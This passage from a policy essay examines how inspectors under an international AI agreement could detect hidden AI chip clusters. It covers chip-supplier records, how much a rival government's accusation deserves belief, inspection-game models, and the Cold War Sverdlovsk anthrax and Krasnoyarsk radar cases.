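But the Dutch government declined to endorse Lutnick's claim, and ASML flatly denied it. ASML would have denied it whether or not it was true, so the denial alone is weak evidence. The list of 340 machines is more valuable because inspectors can check it.

### Taiwan's place in a treaty

Taiwan probably has the most useful records, but it has the weakest legal position. China regards it as a breakaway province, and the United Nations doesn't recognize it as a country. China seems very unlikely to sign an AI treaty that Taiwan could join as a state.

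Other organizations have found ways around this problem. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". It lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency after the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, but the agency's inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear material, partly under an agreement that includes the United States.

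An AI inspectorate could copy the nuclear arrangement, but China might object if the United States helped supply evidence about Chinese chips. A contract between the inspectorate and TSMC would avoid this objection, although TSMC would still need Taiwan's permission to share the records. China might also worry that such a contract treated Taiwan's government as independent.

### What happens as China makes its own chips

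As China makes more of its own chips, foreign suppliers see less of its production. For example, TSMC's records don't include the dies that SMIC makes for Huawei.

Records from foreign memory suppliers may remain useful for longer. The House committee says CXMT, China's main memory company, hasn't reached mass production of high-bandwidth memory, which leaves China with almost no domestic supply. But the committee may be underestimating China, since it repeats the Commerce Department's 2025 estimate for Huawei, which was far below what Huawei shipped.

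ASML's delivery records should lose value more slowly. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, and the machines can stay in use for many years. Most industry experts think China could need a decade to build a fully functional EUV machine, according to The Economist, though Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC are already replacing foreign suppliers in some other chipmaking steps.

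The United States could end ASML's view of Chinese factories before China does. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) records a Dutch government warning that the MATCH Act could require licenses, which would be refused by default, to service machines already in China. If ASML's engineers had to leave, they could no longer observe the factories, and any remote data would probably stop too.

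Inspectors would then need access to the Chinese factories themselves. They should at least be able to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex.

### How supplier records could check both powers

The best argument for using supplier records is that they cover the United States, where China has no export records to follow. American AI companies get most of their advanced chips from TSMC, with memory from the same three companies. A secret American government project would probably have to buy chips from one of these companies' customers or divert them from a declared data center. If suppliers reported every shipment to inspectors, the inspectors could add up American purchases and compare the total with what the United States had declared.

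The records would also be harder to fake than a tip. Companies create them to get paid, usually before anyone makes an accusation. To invent 20,000 missing Chinese chips, Washington would need TSMC, a memory company and a server maker to change their books in matching ways. China would have less reason to complain about bias if suppliers sent the same form directly to the inspectors for both Nvidia's orders and a Chinese company's.

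Even so, the United States might be able to hide chips made on its own soil by ordering a factory to keep a contract secret. The records would also miss chips that changed hands after delivery and would rarely identify a building. In the smelter example, they might show that a company had bought 20,000 chips and that its declared data centers contained none of them. The inspectors would still have to find the smelter, but they could ask country B where the chips were without relying on country A.

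## When a rival's accusation should be believed

Country A tells the inspectors that country B is running 20,000 H100-equivalents in the disused smelter. The inspectors have no chip records or photographs yet, only A's word. The credibility of A's tip is how much it should change what they believe. This differs from A's honesty, because a hostile government can produce tips that deserve a lot of belief, and careless analysts can make an honest government's tips deserve almost none.

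### What one tip is worth

Inspectors first need a "prior", which is their estimate, before the tip, of how likely the hidden site is to exist. They also need to estimate how often the rival would make this accusation if the site existed, and how often if it didn't. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the tip's likelihood ratio.

Suppose the prior is 5%, and A accuses 60% of the buildings that contain hidden chips. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 buildings like the smelter, 50 would contain hidden chips, and A would accuse 30 of them. If A is careful and accuses only 10% of innocent buildings, it would also accuse 95 of the other 950. So 30 of its 125 accusations would be true, and a tip should raise the inspectors' belief from 5% to 24%. If A is careless or malicious and accuses 40% of innocent buildings, only 30 of its 410 accusations would be true, and belief should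 rise to about 7%.

Now suppose the inspectors find evidence that didn't come from A, such as sales records for 20,000 chips that B's declared data centers don't contain. If such records are ten times as likely when the site exists, their likelihood ratio is 10. The rule for combining evidence is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A belief of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The careful accuser's tip has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the odds to 6 to 19. The sales records multiply the odds by another 10, to 60 to 19, which is a probability of about 76%.

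| | Careful accuser | Careless accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuses when a site exists | 60% | 60% |
| Accuses when there is none | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a tip | 6 | 1.5 |
| Belief after a tip | 24% | 7% |
| Belief after a tip and the sales records | 76% | 44% |
| Belief after silence | 2.3% | 3.4% |

The multiplication works only if the new evidence is independent. If an ally's warning is based on A's own intercept, belief should stay close to 24%.

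A belief of 24% is a good reason to visit the smelter, though it is far too low to declare B guilty. Even 7% might justify buying some old satellite images.

### If talk costs nothing

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In the extreme case, A gains from every accusation, true or false, so it always accuses. Its tips then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the inspectors should keep their estimate at 5%.

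Usually the two sides' interests overlap a little. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender whose message influences what a receiver does. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later repaired mistakes in the proof in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem was correct.)

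For example, suppose B has hidden between 0 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, with every amount equally likely. The inspectors want a response that fits the true amount. A knows that amount and wants a response that fits an amount 10,000 higher. If the inspectors believed A's exact figures, A would overstate the amount by 10,000. The inspectors would learn to subtract 10,000, A would add more, and soon the figures would be useless.

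A can still credibly say "under 30,000" or "over 30,000". The inspectors would respond as if the true number were the middle of the range, which is 15,000 or 65,000. If the truth is exactly 30,000, A wants them to respond as if it were 40,000, which is 25,000 away from either response. If the truth is lower, "over 30,000" would cause a stronger response than even A wants, so A tells the truth. As A's wish to exaggerate grows from 10,000 to 25,000, the dividing line falls from 30,000 to zero, at which point A's messages carry no information.

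So inspectors shouldn't treat a vague tip as evasive. If A can't prove anything, "a large cluster" may be the most it can credibly say, and a precise claim like "exactly 20,000 chips" would give inspectors no more information.

### Evidence that inspectors can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom instead assumed that a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker shows.

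Suppose A's evidence is a photograph, and inspectors can confirm its time and location. If A has the most damning photograph possible, A will show it, so inspectors can infer that a country that shows nothing has something weaker. A country with a slightly less damning photograph will therefore also want to show it, to avoid being taken for one with a weaker photograph. The same reasoning applies to each weaker photograph in turn, until only a country with no useful evidence shows nothing. Inspectors could therefore assume that a country has no proof if it claims to have some but says it can't show it.

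The argument assumes that showing evidence does the accuser no harm, which is often false for intelligence agencies. The American officials who withheld their evidence about the ASML machine might have had a weak case, or an excellent source they were afraid of losing.

The same logic puts more pressure on B, which knows what is in its own smelter and can prove its innocence by letting inspectors in. If B would refuse entry 90% of the time when the building held chips and 30% of the time when it didn't (perhaps because B makes missile parts there), a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 3. After a careful accuser's tip, a refusal would raise the probability that the building holds chips from 24% to about 49%. A state with many military secrets has more innocent reasons to refuse, so its refusals are weaker evidence.

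### Paying to be believed

A speaker can also gain credibility by doing something expensive. The standard example in international relations is a government that mobilizes its army to show it is willing to fight.

What accusers must give up to make an accusation has to deter liars more than honest accusers. Suppose a true tip is worth 5 to A and a false one is worth 2, in whatever units A cares about. If every accuser had to give up 3, A would gain 2 from a true tip but lose 1 from a false one, so only honest accusers would come forward.

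Exposing a secret source should make an accusation more credible only if inspectors can confirm that the agent exists and had access to the smelter. Without that check, a liar could invent an agent and lose nothing, while an honest accuser would lose a real one. An offer to open one of A's own sensitive sites would be harder to fake.

### Messengers who take sides

In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig had an envoy warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the ruler didn't believe it. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian sources say he warned Slobodan Milosevic that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that the difference was bias. Haig sympathized with Britain and would have given the same warning even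 if Britain had been bluffing, whereas Russia sympathized with Serbia and had no wish to frighten it into a needless concession. (Kydd acknowledges that others doubt the invasion threat decided the matter.)

Kydd's model also implies that a neutral country may not be believed. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war wants both sides to make concessions, so it will tell each that the other is ready to fight, whether or not this is true. Both sides know this and ignore the mediator. To be believed when advising a concession, a mediator has to be somewhat biased toward the side it is advising.

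Similarly, in the smelter case, a neutral government that cares mainly about preserving the agreement could have a reason to tell inspectors that the building is probably empty. Inspectors should discount that reassurance, but take the same government seriously if it says there are chips inside.

An accusation from B's friend could be even stronger evidence. Suppose a friendly government would report a real site only 20% of the time but would falsely accuse B only 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 20, so one tip would raise the probability that B has a hidden site from 5% to about 51%. That is more than twice the probability a careful rival's tip would justify, although the friend would miss or conceal most sites.

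Kydd assumes that the mediator prefers at least some agreements to a breakdown. An inspectorate couldn't assume the same of A, which might want the agreement to collapse and B to take the blame.

### What a penalty does

An agreement could punish false tips, for example with a fine or the loss of some inspection rights. Keep the values of 5 for a true tip and 2 for a false one, and suppose inspection clears an innocent site 80% of the time. The other 20% of visits are inconclusive, perhaps because B obstructs them. If the accuser pays a penalty *F* whenever inspectors clear the site, a tip that A knows to be false is worth

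2 − 0.8*F*

This is zero when *F* is 2.5. A would then gain nothing by lying, but would still want to report anything it thought might be true.

A larger penalty would start to silence honest governments, which are seldom certain. If A thinks the site exists with probability *q*, and inspectors never clear a guilty site, the tip is worth

5*q* + (1 − *q*)(2 − 0.8*F*)

With a penalty of 5, this becomes 7*q* − 2, so A reports only if it is at least 2/7 (about 29%) sure. Inspectors would lose many useful tips, since they would probably want to hear about a building with a one-in-five chance of holding 20,000 hidden chips. If inspectors also wrongly cleared one guilty site in five, A would have to be 33% sure before reporting.

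The right penalty depends on numbers that inspectors would struggle to estimate. If B obstructed inspections so much that they cleared only 40% of innocent sites, the penalty needed to deter liars would double to 5. If a false tip were worth 10 to A because it could justify new restrictions on B's chip supply, the penalty would have to be 12.5 even with good inspections.

Inspectors could avoid discouraging honest accusers by punishing only deliberate lies, but they would then have to show what the accuser believed when it sent the tip. That usually requires seeing the accuser's intelligence files.

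### Silence, and accusations in return

If A would normally report a site, its failure to accuse B is mild evidence that B doesn't have one. For the careful accuser in the table, silence lowers the estimated probability of a site from 5% to 2.3%.

A's silence is much weaker evidence that no site exists if A protects its sources. Suppose A finds the site just as often but reports only a third of what it finds, so it accuses 20% of the time when a site exists. Its silence would then lower the probability that a site exists only to about 4.5%.

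Retaliation can make both accusations and silence less informative. Suppose inspectors visit B's smelter because of A's tip, and B responds by accusing A of hiding chips on a military base. B is normally careful about making accusations, but it is now angry and makes one in half of the cases where it would otherwise have said nothing. It would therefore accuse A 80% of the time if the chips existed and 55% if they didn't. The inspectors should raise their estimate of the chance that the chips exist from 5% to 7%, whereas the same tip a month earlier should have raised it to 24%.

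Fear of retaliation also discourages honest tips. If A expects to lose 3 from retaliation after any accusation, then even with the modest penalty of 2.5 it will keep quiet unless it is at least 60% sure. Two governments that expected this might each know about the other's hidden site and say nothing, so both would appear to inspectors to be complying.

### How to use a limited number of inspections

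Inspectors also have to decide which tips to follow up. "Inspection games" model an inspector with limited resources and an opponent who may cheat. Dresher developed an early one at RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In it, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods. The opponent, who can count the visits, chooses when to cheat and gets caught if the inspector visits in the same period.

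von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general solution. If catching a violation is worth as much to the inspector as missing one costs, an inspector with three visits in twelve months should make one in the first month with probability

(1 + 11 + 55) ÷ (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) ≈ 22%

With seven visits, the figure is 45%. These figures are also the inspector's chances of catching an opponent who cheats in the first month. Three visits spread evenly over twelve months would give a 25% chance in each month, but the opponent could wait until the inspector had used all three. The best schedule therefore saves some visits for later.

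In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

A good tip would help an inspector in Dresher's game a lot, because the inspector would know when to visit. A bad tip would waste a visit, and an inspector with two visits instead of three would have only a 15% chance in the first month. If inspectors had to follow up every tip, B could get a friendly government to send three false tips, wait for the visits to run out, and then cheat safely.

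Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain in *Inspection games* that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector announces how likely a visit is in each period but not when the visits will happen, and the opponent obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. An inspectorate might copy this by always following up strong tips and choosing at random which weak ones to follow up. However, the game fits a nuclear test better than a hidden data center, because a data center would still be there a month later.

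*On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* models two rivals who compete for a prize and can each cheat. A controller then invites the loser to accuse the winner, and tests the winner only if the loser does. In the model, only losers who also cheated make accusations, and the arrangement reduces cheating and requires fewer tests. Presumably a cheat who still lost has better reason than an honest loser to suspect the winner. If the United States and China behaved like this, inspectors who received a tip from one about the other should also consider whether the sender is cheating too.

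### Blaming the wrong country

Inspectors might find a real hidden cluster and still not know who owns it, particularly if a shell company rents the site in a third country. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem for cyberattacks and distinguishes three mistakes: seeing an attack that didn't happen, missing one that did, and blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, American investigators traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi and initially blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

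In their model, one country's cheating encourages the others to cheat. Suppose a hidden cluster is equally likely to belong to any of three governments, A, B and C. If B starts hiding clusters three times as often as before, the probability that a newly found one belongs to B rises from one third to 60%, and the probability for each of the others falls to 20%. A and C, either of which could be the accuser, can then cheat more safely because inspectors will probably blame B.

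Better attribution doesn't always improve deterrence either. Suppose inspectors are 70% sure that B owns a cluster, and they punish when they are at least 60% sure. A new test then makes them 90% sure in half of such cases and 50% sure in the rest. They now punish B only when they are 90% sure. They wrongly punish B less often, but B escapes in more than a third of the cases where it is guilty, up from none before the test. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender can deter more by committing in advance to how it will respond, although it may be best to respond less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

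### Models of an AI agreement

Formal models of cheating on AI agreements are rare, and none seems to include false accusations by a rival. The closest, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country can secretly resume development, and if monitoring then produces a finding, the other can respond by restarting too.

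Gan gives each country 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both end up racing. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it fails. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection games, which is that a rational cheat goes ahead only if the chance of getting caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

With Gan's numbers, this is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. So monitoring doesn't have to be very good to deter governments that calculate like this. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as the countries in Gan's example would pay for.

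Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. A simple adjustment suggests how much this assumption matters. If a country that complied still faced a 20% chance that a false accusation would lead its rival to restart, compliance would be worth only 2.2, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 32% to about 45%. The required rate rises because false accusations make compliance less rewarding.

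Gan's "clock" is the computing power that both countries keep adding during the pause. Because of this growth, a follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that began two years later would need less than six. With the same monitoring, the chance of detecting the cheating in time would fall from 32% to about 17%. Inspectors who are 24% sure about the smelter might be able to spend most of a year looking for better evidence early in a pause, but not later.

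The payoffs in the model are illustrative, and Gan says that some of them have no evidence behind them. Research on hidden projects is also at an early stage. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions about a proposed pause between the United States and China, calls its modeling of covert projects a current best guess. It also reports a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson that computing power would build up under such a plan, and developers could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. If a false accusation ended the pause, the race that followed could therefore be faster than the one before it.

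### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a government as one person with one goal. But an intelligence agency might write that the smelter "may" contain chips, and a minister who wants to leave the agreement might repeat the claim without the "may". The inspectors would need to know how often the agency is wrong and how often the minister is.

Inspectors would also have trouble measuring A's accuracy. Suppose A has sent five tips and inspectors have cleared four of the sites. That is some evidence of how many of A's tips are true, but inspectors can't tell how often A accuses innocent buildings, because nobody knows how many innocent buildings A looked at and didn't report. Five tips is also a small sample, and B may have emptied one of the sites before inspectors arrived.

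Daley argues that how much doubt to tolerate is a political decision, and that opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Those checks make the other side more afraid of espionage, so it allows less access, which leaves more doubt. An accuser could exploit this cycle with a tip that inspectors can never fully disprove.

Even the 5% prior would be controversial. An American inspector might start out 20% confident that China was using the building, and a Chinese inspector only 1%. Even if they agreed on how reliable the accuser was and both gave its tip a likelihood ratio of 6, the American should end up at 60% and the Chinese inspector at about 6%.

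## Sverdlovsk and Krasnoyarsk: two accusations later admitted

During the Cold War, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking two arms-control treaties they had both signed in 1972. The accusations concerned a military germ laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow denied both for years before admitting them, so outsiders can now study how true accusations from a rival were received when there was no inspectorate. The two cases are probably not typical. The admissions came from a Soviet government that was trying to reform and from the Russian government that replaced it, and a more secure government might still be denying the violations.

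### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects grazing animals. The city, now called Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million people and was largely closed to foreigners. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, allowed the Soviet Union to keep small quantities of anthrax for protective research, but not to produce it as a weapon.

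The first reports came from Russian émigrés that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes a newspaper story about thousands of deaths and an émigré who told American intelligence of 40 to 60. The CIA initially thought the evidence was too weak to blame a weapons site. When more detailed reports appeared in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs of a visit by the Soviet defense minister. Apparently nobody had understood what this evidence meant when it was collected.

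In March 1980, the United States asked Moscow to explain the outbreak. Moscow replied that people had eaten tainted meat, and the Soviet news agency TASS published an article called "A Germ of Lying". The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* records that a committee of American intelligence agencies thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks, but thought there wasn't enough evidence of current production.

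The Americans were right that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, but they got several details wrong. Early reports described an explosion, but later accounts blame a missing filter. The CIA also believed that soldiers had handled the response almost alone and counted this as evidence of a weapons accident, but later research found that soldiers had done very little of the work. An inspector who looked for signs of an explosion and a military response, and found neither, might have dismissed a true tip.

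### Why the meat story seemed plausible

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to review its evidence. Much of it consisted of secondhand reports from Soviet doctors, and Meselson doubted the sources were reliable. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. U.S. intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that investigators later failed to substantiate.

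Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and vets had reported sick livestock before doctors reported sick people. The length of the outbreak also seemed to support the contaminated meat explanation. Scientists had estimated from very limited data that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within two to six days, but people in Sverdlovsk were still falling ill in mid-May. If the estimate was right, a single cloud of spores in early April couldn't explain those later cases, whereas families might eat infected meat over several weeks. American analysts suggested that the cloud killed the first victims and contaminated meat killed the later ones.

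In 1988, Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented 96 cases, along with autopsy data. They said 79 people had caught intestinal anthrax from meat, 64 of whom died, and 17 had caught the milder skin form. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it, but he still wanted a thorough investigation.

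This was a reasonable reading of the available evidence, but the Soviet side had chosen that evidence, and nobody from outside could look for more. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders were privately debating how to keep hiding their biological weapons program, according to internal documents published by Hoffman (2010).

### How a map settled the question

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a military biological site had caused the outbreak. In May, a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He published no evidence, and the official in charge of Russia's biological disarmament soon expressed doubt.

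Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published the evidence in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They visited the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of 68 dead that the government had made to compensate families. They documented 77 cases, including 66 deaths. The true total may be higher, and a later review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, treats it as unknown.

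The team then worked out where patients had been during the day in the first week of April. They had home and work addresses for 66 patients (not the same group as the 66 who died). Of these, 60 had lived, worked or attended army classes in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

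Five army reservists helped establish the date. They lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but on Monday, April 2, they started daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19. Airport weather records show that the wind blew along the strip, away from Compound 19, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that day. During the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the airport's reports recorded wind from that direction. The first recorded patient fell ill on April 4, and the first sheep died on April 5.

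There is no reason for anthrax cases caused by tainted meat to line up with the wind. If the line of cases had pointed in a random direction, it would have had about a one-in-twelve chance of falling within the 30-degree band of that Monday's wind. It would also have had to start at a suspected weapons site by coincidence.

The long outbreak was compatible with a single cloud. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and the last recorded patient fell ill on May 15, 43 days after April 2. Critics also objected that a leak should have infected far more people close to Compound 19 than farther away. In the team's model, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 m and 3 km, but the cloud also widened and reached more people, so the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of 4.

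The size of the leak is less certain. About 2% of the workers in a factory building 2.8 km downwind caught anthrax. If people vary greatly in susceptibility, inhaling nine spores each would be enough to kill 2% of them, and the whole leak could have weighed a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible and it takes 45,000 spores each to kill half of them, killing 2% takes about 1,300 spores each, and the leak would have been about 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

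American analysts thought pounds of anthrax must have escaped. The amount mattered because a tiny leak might have come from research that the convention allowed. But a small leak can also come from a large plant, so the map couldn't show what Compound 19 was making. Former insiders were more useful on that point. Ken Alibek, once a deputy director of the Soviet program, said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He also told the documentary program Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter.

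Genetic tests on victims' tissue haven't changed the conclusion. In 1998, a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, argued that scientists had found four strains of anthrax, too many for a single release. But several strains would be at least as surprising in meat from one animal outbreak, and a laboratory can keep many. Yevstigneyev also said that nobody on the base, Compound 19, had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five of its residents. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* later reconstructed the genome from two victims' tissue and found an ordinary strain with no sign of engineering. A sick sheep could carry an ordinary strain too, so the genome doesn't help much in choosing between tainted meat and a laboratory release.

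### A radar in the wrong place

Krasnoyarsk was a much simpler case because the evidence was a radar 86 meters high. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A large radar deep inside the country might help guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, banning them would delay any attempt to build a nationwide defense. The treaty allowed radars for tracking objects in space to stand anywhere.

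In July 1983, American analysts studying satellite images noticed a huge radar under construction in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) places it about 760 km from the nearest border, facing northeast across Soviet territory. The analysts found that its antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of known Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the radars that managed Moscow's missile defense had antennas tilted at 25 degrees. It also filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage.

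By comparing the radar's progress with that of similar radars, the analysts estimated that construction had started two to two and a half years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* blamed cloud and the long Arctic night for the delay in spotting it. Satellites therefore can't be relied on to catch every large building during construction.

Moscow said the radar was for tracking satellites, but in an internal note, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party arms-control official, acknowledged that it contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. The Soviet Union chose the site mostly to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, explains that a legal site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure.

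American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose. The Defense Department stressed that it could become part of a nationwide missile defense, while CIA officials said it could give early warning of an attack, The New York Times reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). A secret CIA report from June 1986 correctly identified the radar's purpose as early warning and explained why it was in the wrong place, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010). The government kept that report classified until 2000.

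Paul Warnke, Robert McNamara and other prominent advocates of arms control, who had no wish to help the Reagan administration, publicly agreed that the radar broke the treaty. In April 1987, a Swedish company released a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). A neutral country could therefore check the basic facts even then.

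### The tour, and the tour that didn't happen

In September 1987, the Soviet Union let three Democratic members of Congress, four of their staff and two scientists into the Krasnoyarsk radar site. The visitors spent four hours there and took about 1,000 photographs. They found shoddy construction and no protection against a nuclear blast, and concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be useful for missile defense. They also said it did not violate the treaty "at this time", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported. The radar was at least two years from completion.

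The visit produced good evidence against the Pentagon's more alarming theory, but very little about whether the radar was legal, which depended on where it stood and which way it faced. Reagan's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987) said the visit had changed nothing. Congress mostly agreed with him, and the House had voted 416 to 0 earlier that year that the radar broke the treaty.

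That February, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had proposed showing Americans another secret site, Sary Shagan, where the Pentagon wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. A visit would have disproved this, but the Communist Party leadership refused after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Americans who visited two years later found lasers no more powerful than those Western factories could buy.

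An outsider could easily have taken this refusal as a sign of guilt, when the real reason was embarrassment. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, had made both the true claim about Krasnoyarsk and the false one about the lasers in one speech in November 1986. A listener who believed or rejected the whole speech would have been wrong about one of the two claims.

### Thule, Fylingdales and the admission

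The Soviet Union also accused the United States over two radars, a new one already in service at Thule, in Greenland, and another under construction at Fylingdales, in England. Neither place is on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernizing older radars already there.

The Soviet argument had some basis in the treaty's wording, but it had no bearing on whether Krasnoyarsk was legal. Moscow used it mainly for bargaining. An internal memo, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987), suggested that all three radars be mothballed and both sides drop their claims. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

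Washington refused to trade. In August 1988, it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Washington also rejected Moscow's offer to turn the site into a space research center.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons and gave way in September 1989. On October 23, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". Hoffman finds this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the internal memo two years earlier. Workers began taking the radar down in May 1990.

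| | Sverdlovsk | Krasnoyarsk |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | Roadblocks and trucks, but not the cause of the deaths | The building, its location and its direction |
| Access before the admission | No investigators in the city; Soviet doctors gave talks abroad | One four-hour tour |
| Time to an admission | Almost 12 years from the American charge | Just over 6 years from discovery |
| What ended the dispute | A new government, then a field study | Moscow's wish for another treaty |

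### Would inspectors have been quicker?

A standing inspectorate could have shortened the Sverdlovsk dispute by years if the Soviet Union had let it interview people. Meselson and colleagues mapped the outbreak using the victims' addresses, autopsy findings and weather records, without conducting interviews inside Compound 19. All of this evidence existed by the summer of 1979, and the weather records were available from an archive in Colorado. Inspectors who could talk to the families might have drawn the same map in 1980.

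It is much less certain that the families would have talked, because the KGB was still powerful in 1980 and had already taken the hospital records. Moscow could also have refused entry to protect the city's many other military secrets, so a refusal, as with the smelter, would have been only modest evidence of guilt. Even a successful investigation would not have shown whether Compound 19 was making weapons.

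Inspectors would probably have made less difference at Krasnoyarsk. The two governments already agreed about where the radar stood and which way it faced. They could discuss complaints in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, but only the two parties sat on it, so nobody neutral could rule on the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking space objects. An inspectorate could have compared the radar with others and rejected that claim, perhaps within months. It could also have ruled on Thule and Fylingdales, possibly against the United States.

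But Soviet officials already knew what they had built, and they kept up the denial for almost three years after Katayev wrote his note. A neutral finding would have made the denial more embarrassing and might have persuaded governments that distrusted Washington, but it couldn't have forced Moscow to demolish the radar.

### What an undeclared data center would share

Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large undeclared data center would be a fixed building with visible cooling and power equipment, and its owner would probably offer an innocent explanation, such as ordinary cloud computing. If the agreement required states to report every AI data center, inspectors could compare a satellite image with the list of declared sites. They would still have to show that the building held AI chips, whereas the radar's shape and position revealed what it was.

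The smelter is more like Compound 19 than the Krasnoyarsk radar. Satellites could show trucks and a power line, but the decisive evidence would be indoors, where country B could tamper with it. The smelter would also be harder to investigate from outside than Compound 19 was. The anthrax left graves, tissue samples and grieving relatives across the southern part of the city, but hidden chips would not make people nearby ill. Inspectors would have to look for sales records, electricity readings and former employees, and country B might control most of these.

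Chips are also far easier to move than a radar. At eight chips per server, the smelter's 20,000 chips would fit in 2,500 servers, which trucks could remove while diplomats argued about access.

Delay would also do much more damage with a hidden data center, which could be running from the start. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished when Moscow admitted that it was illegal, so the Soviet Union got no military use out of it during the dispute. Parshall puts the longest worthwhile secret training run at 740 days, so a cheat could finish three, one after another, in the time Moscow took to admit the Krasnoyarsk violation.

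## Accusations that failed, and a tip between rivals that held up

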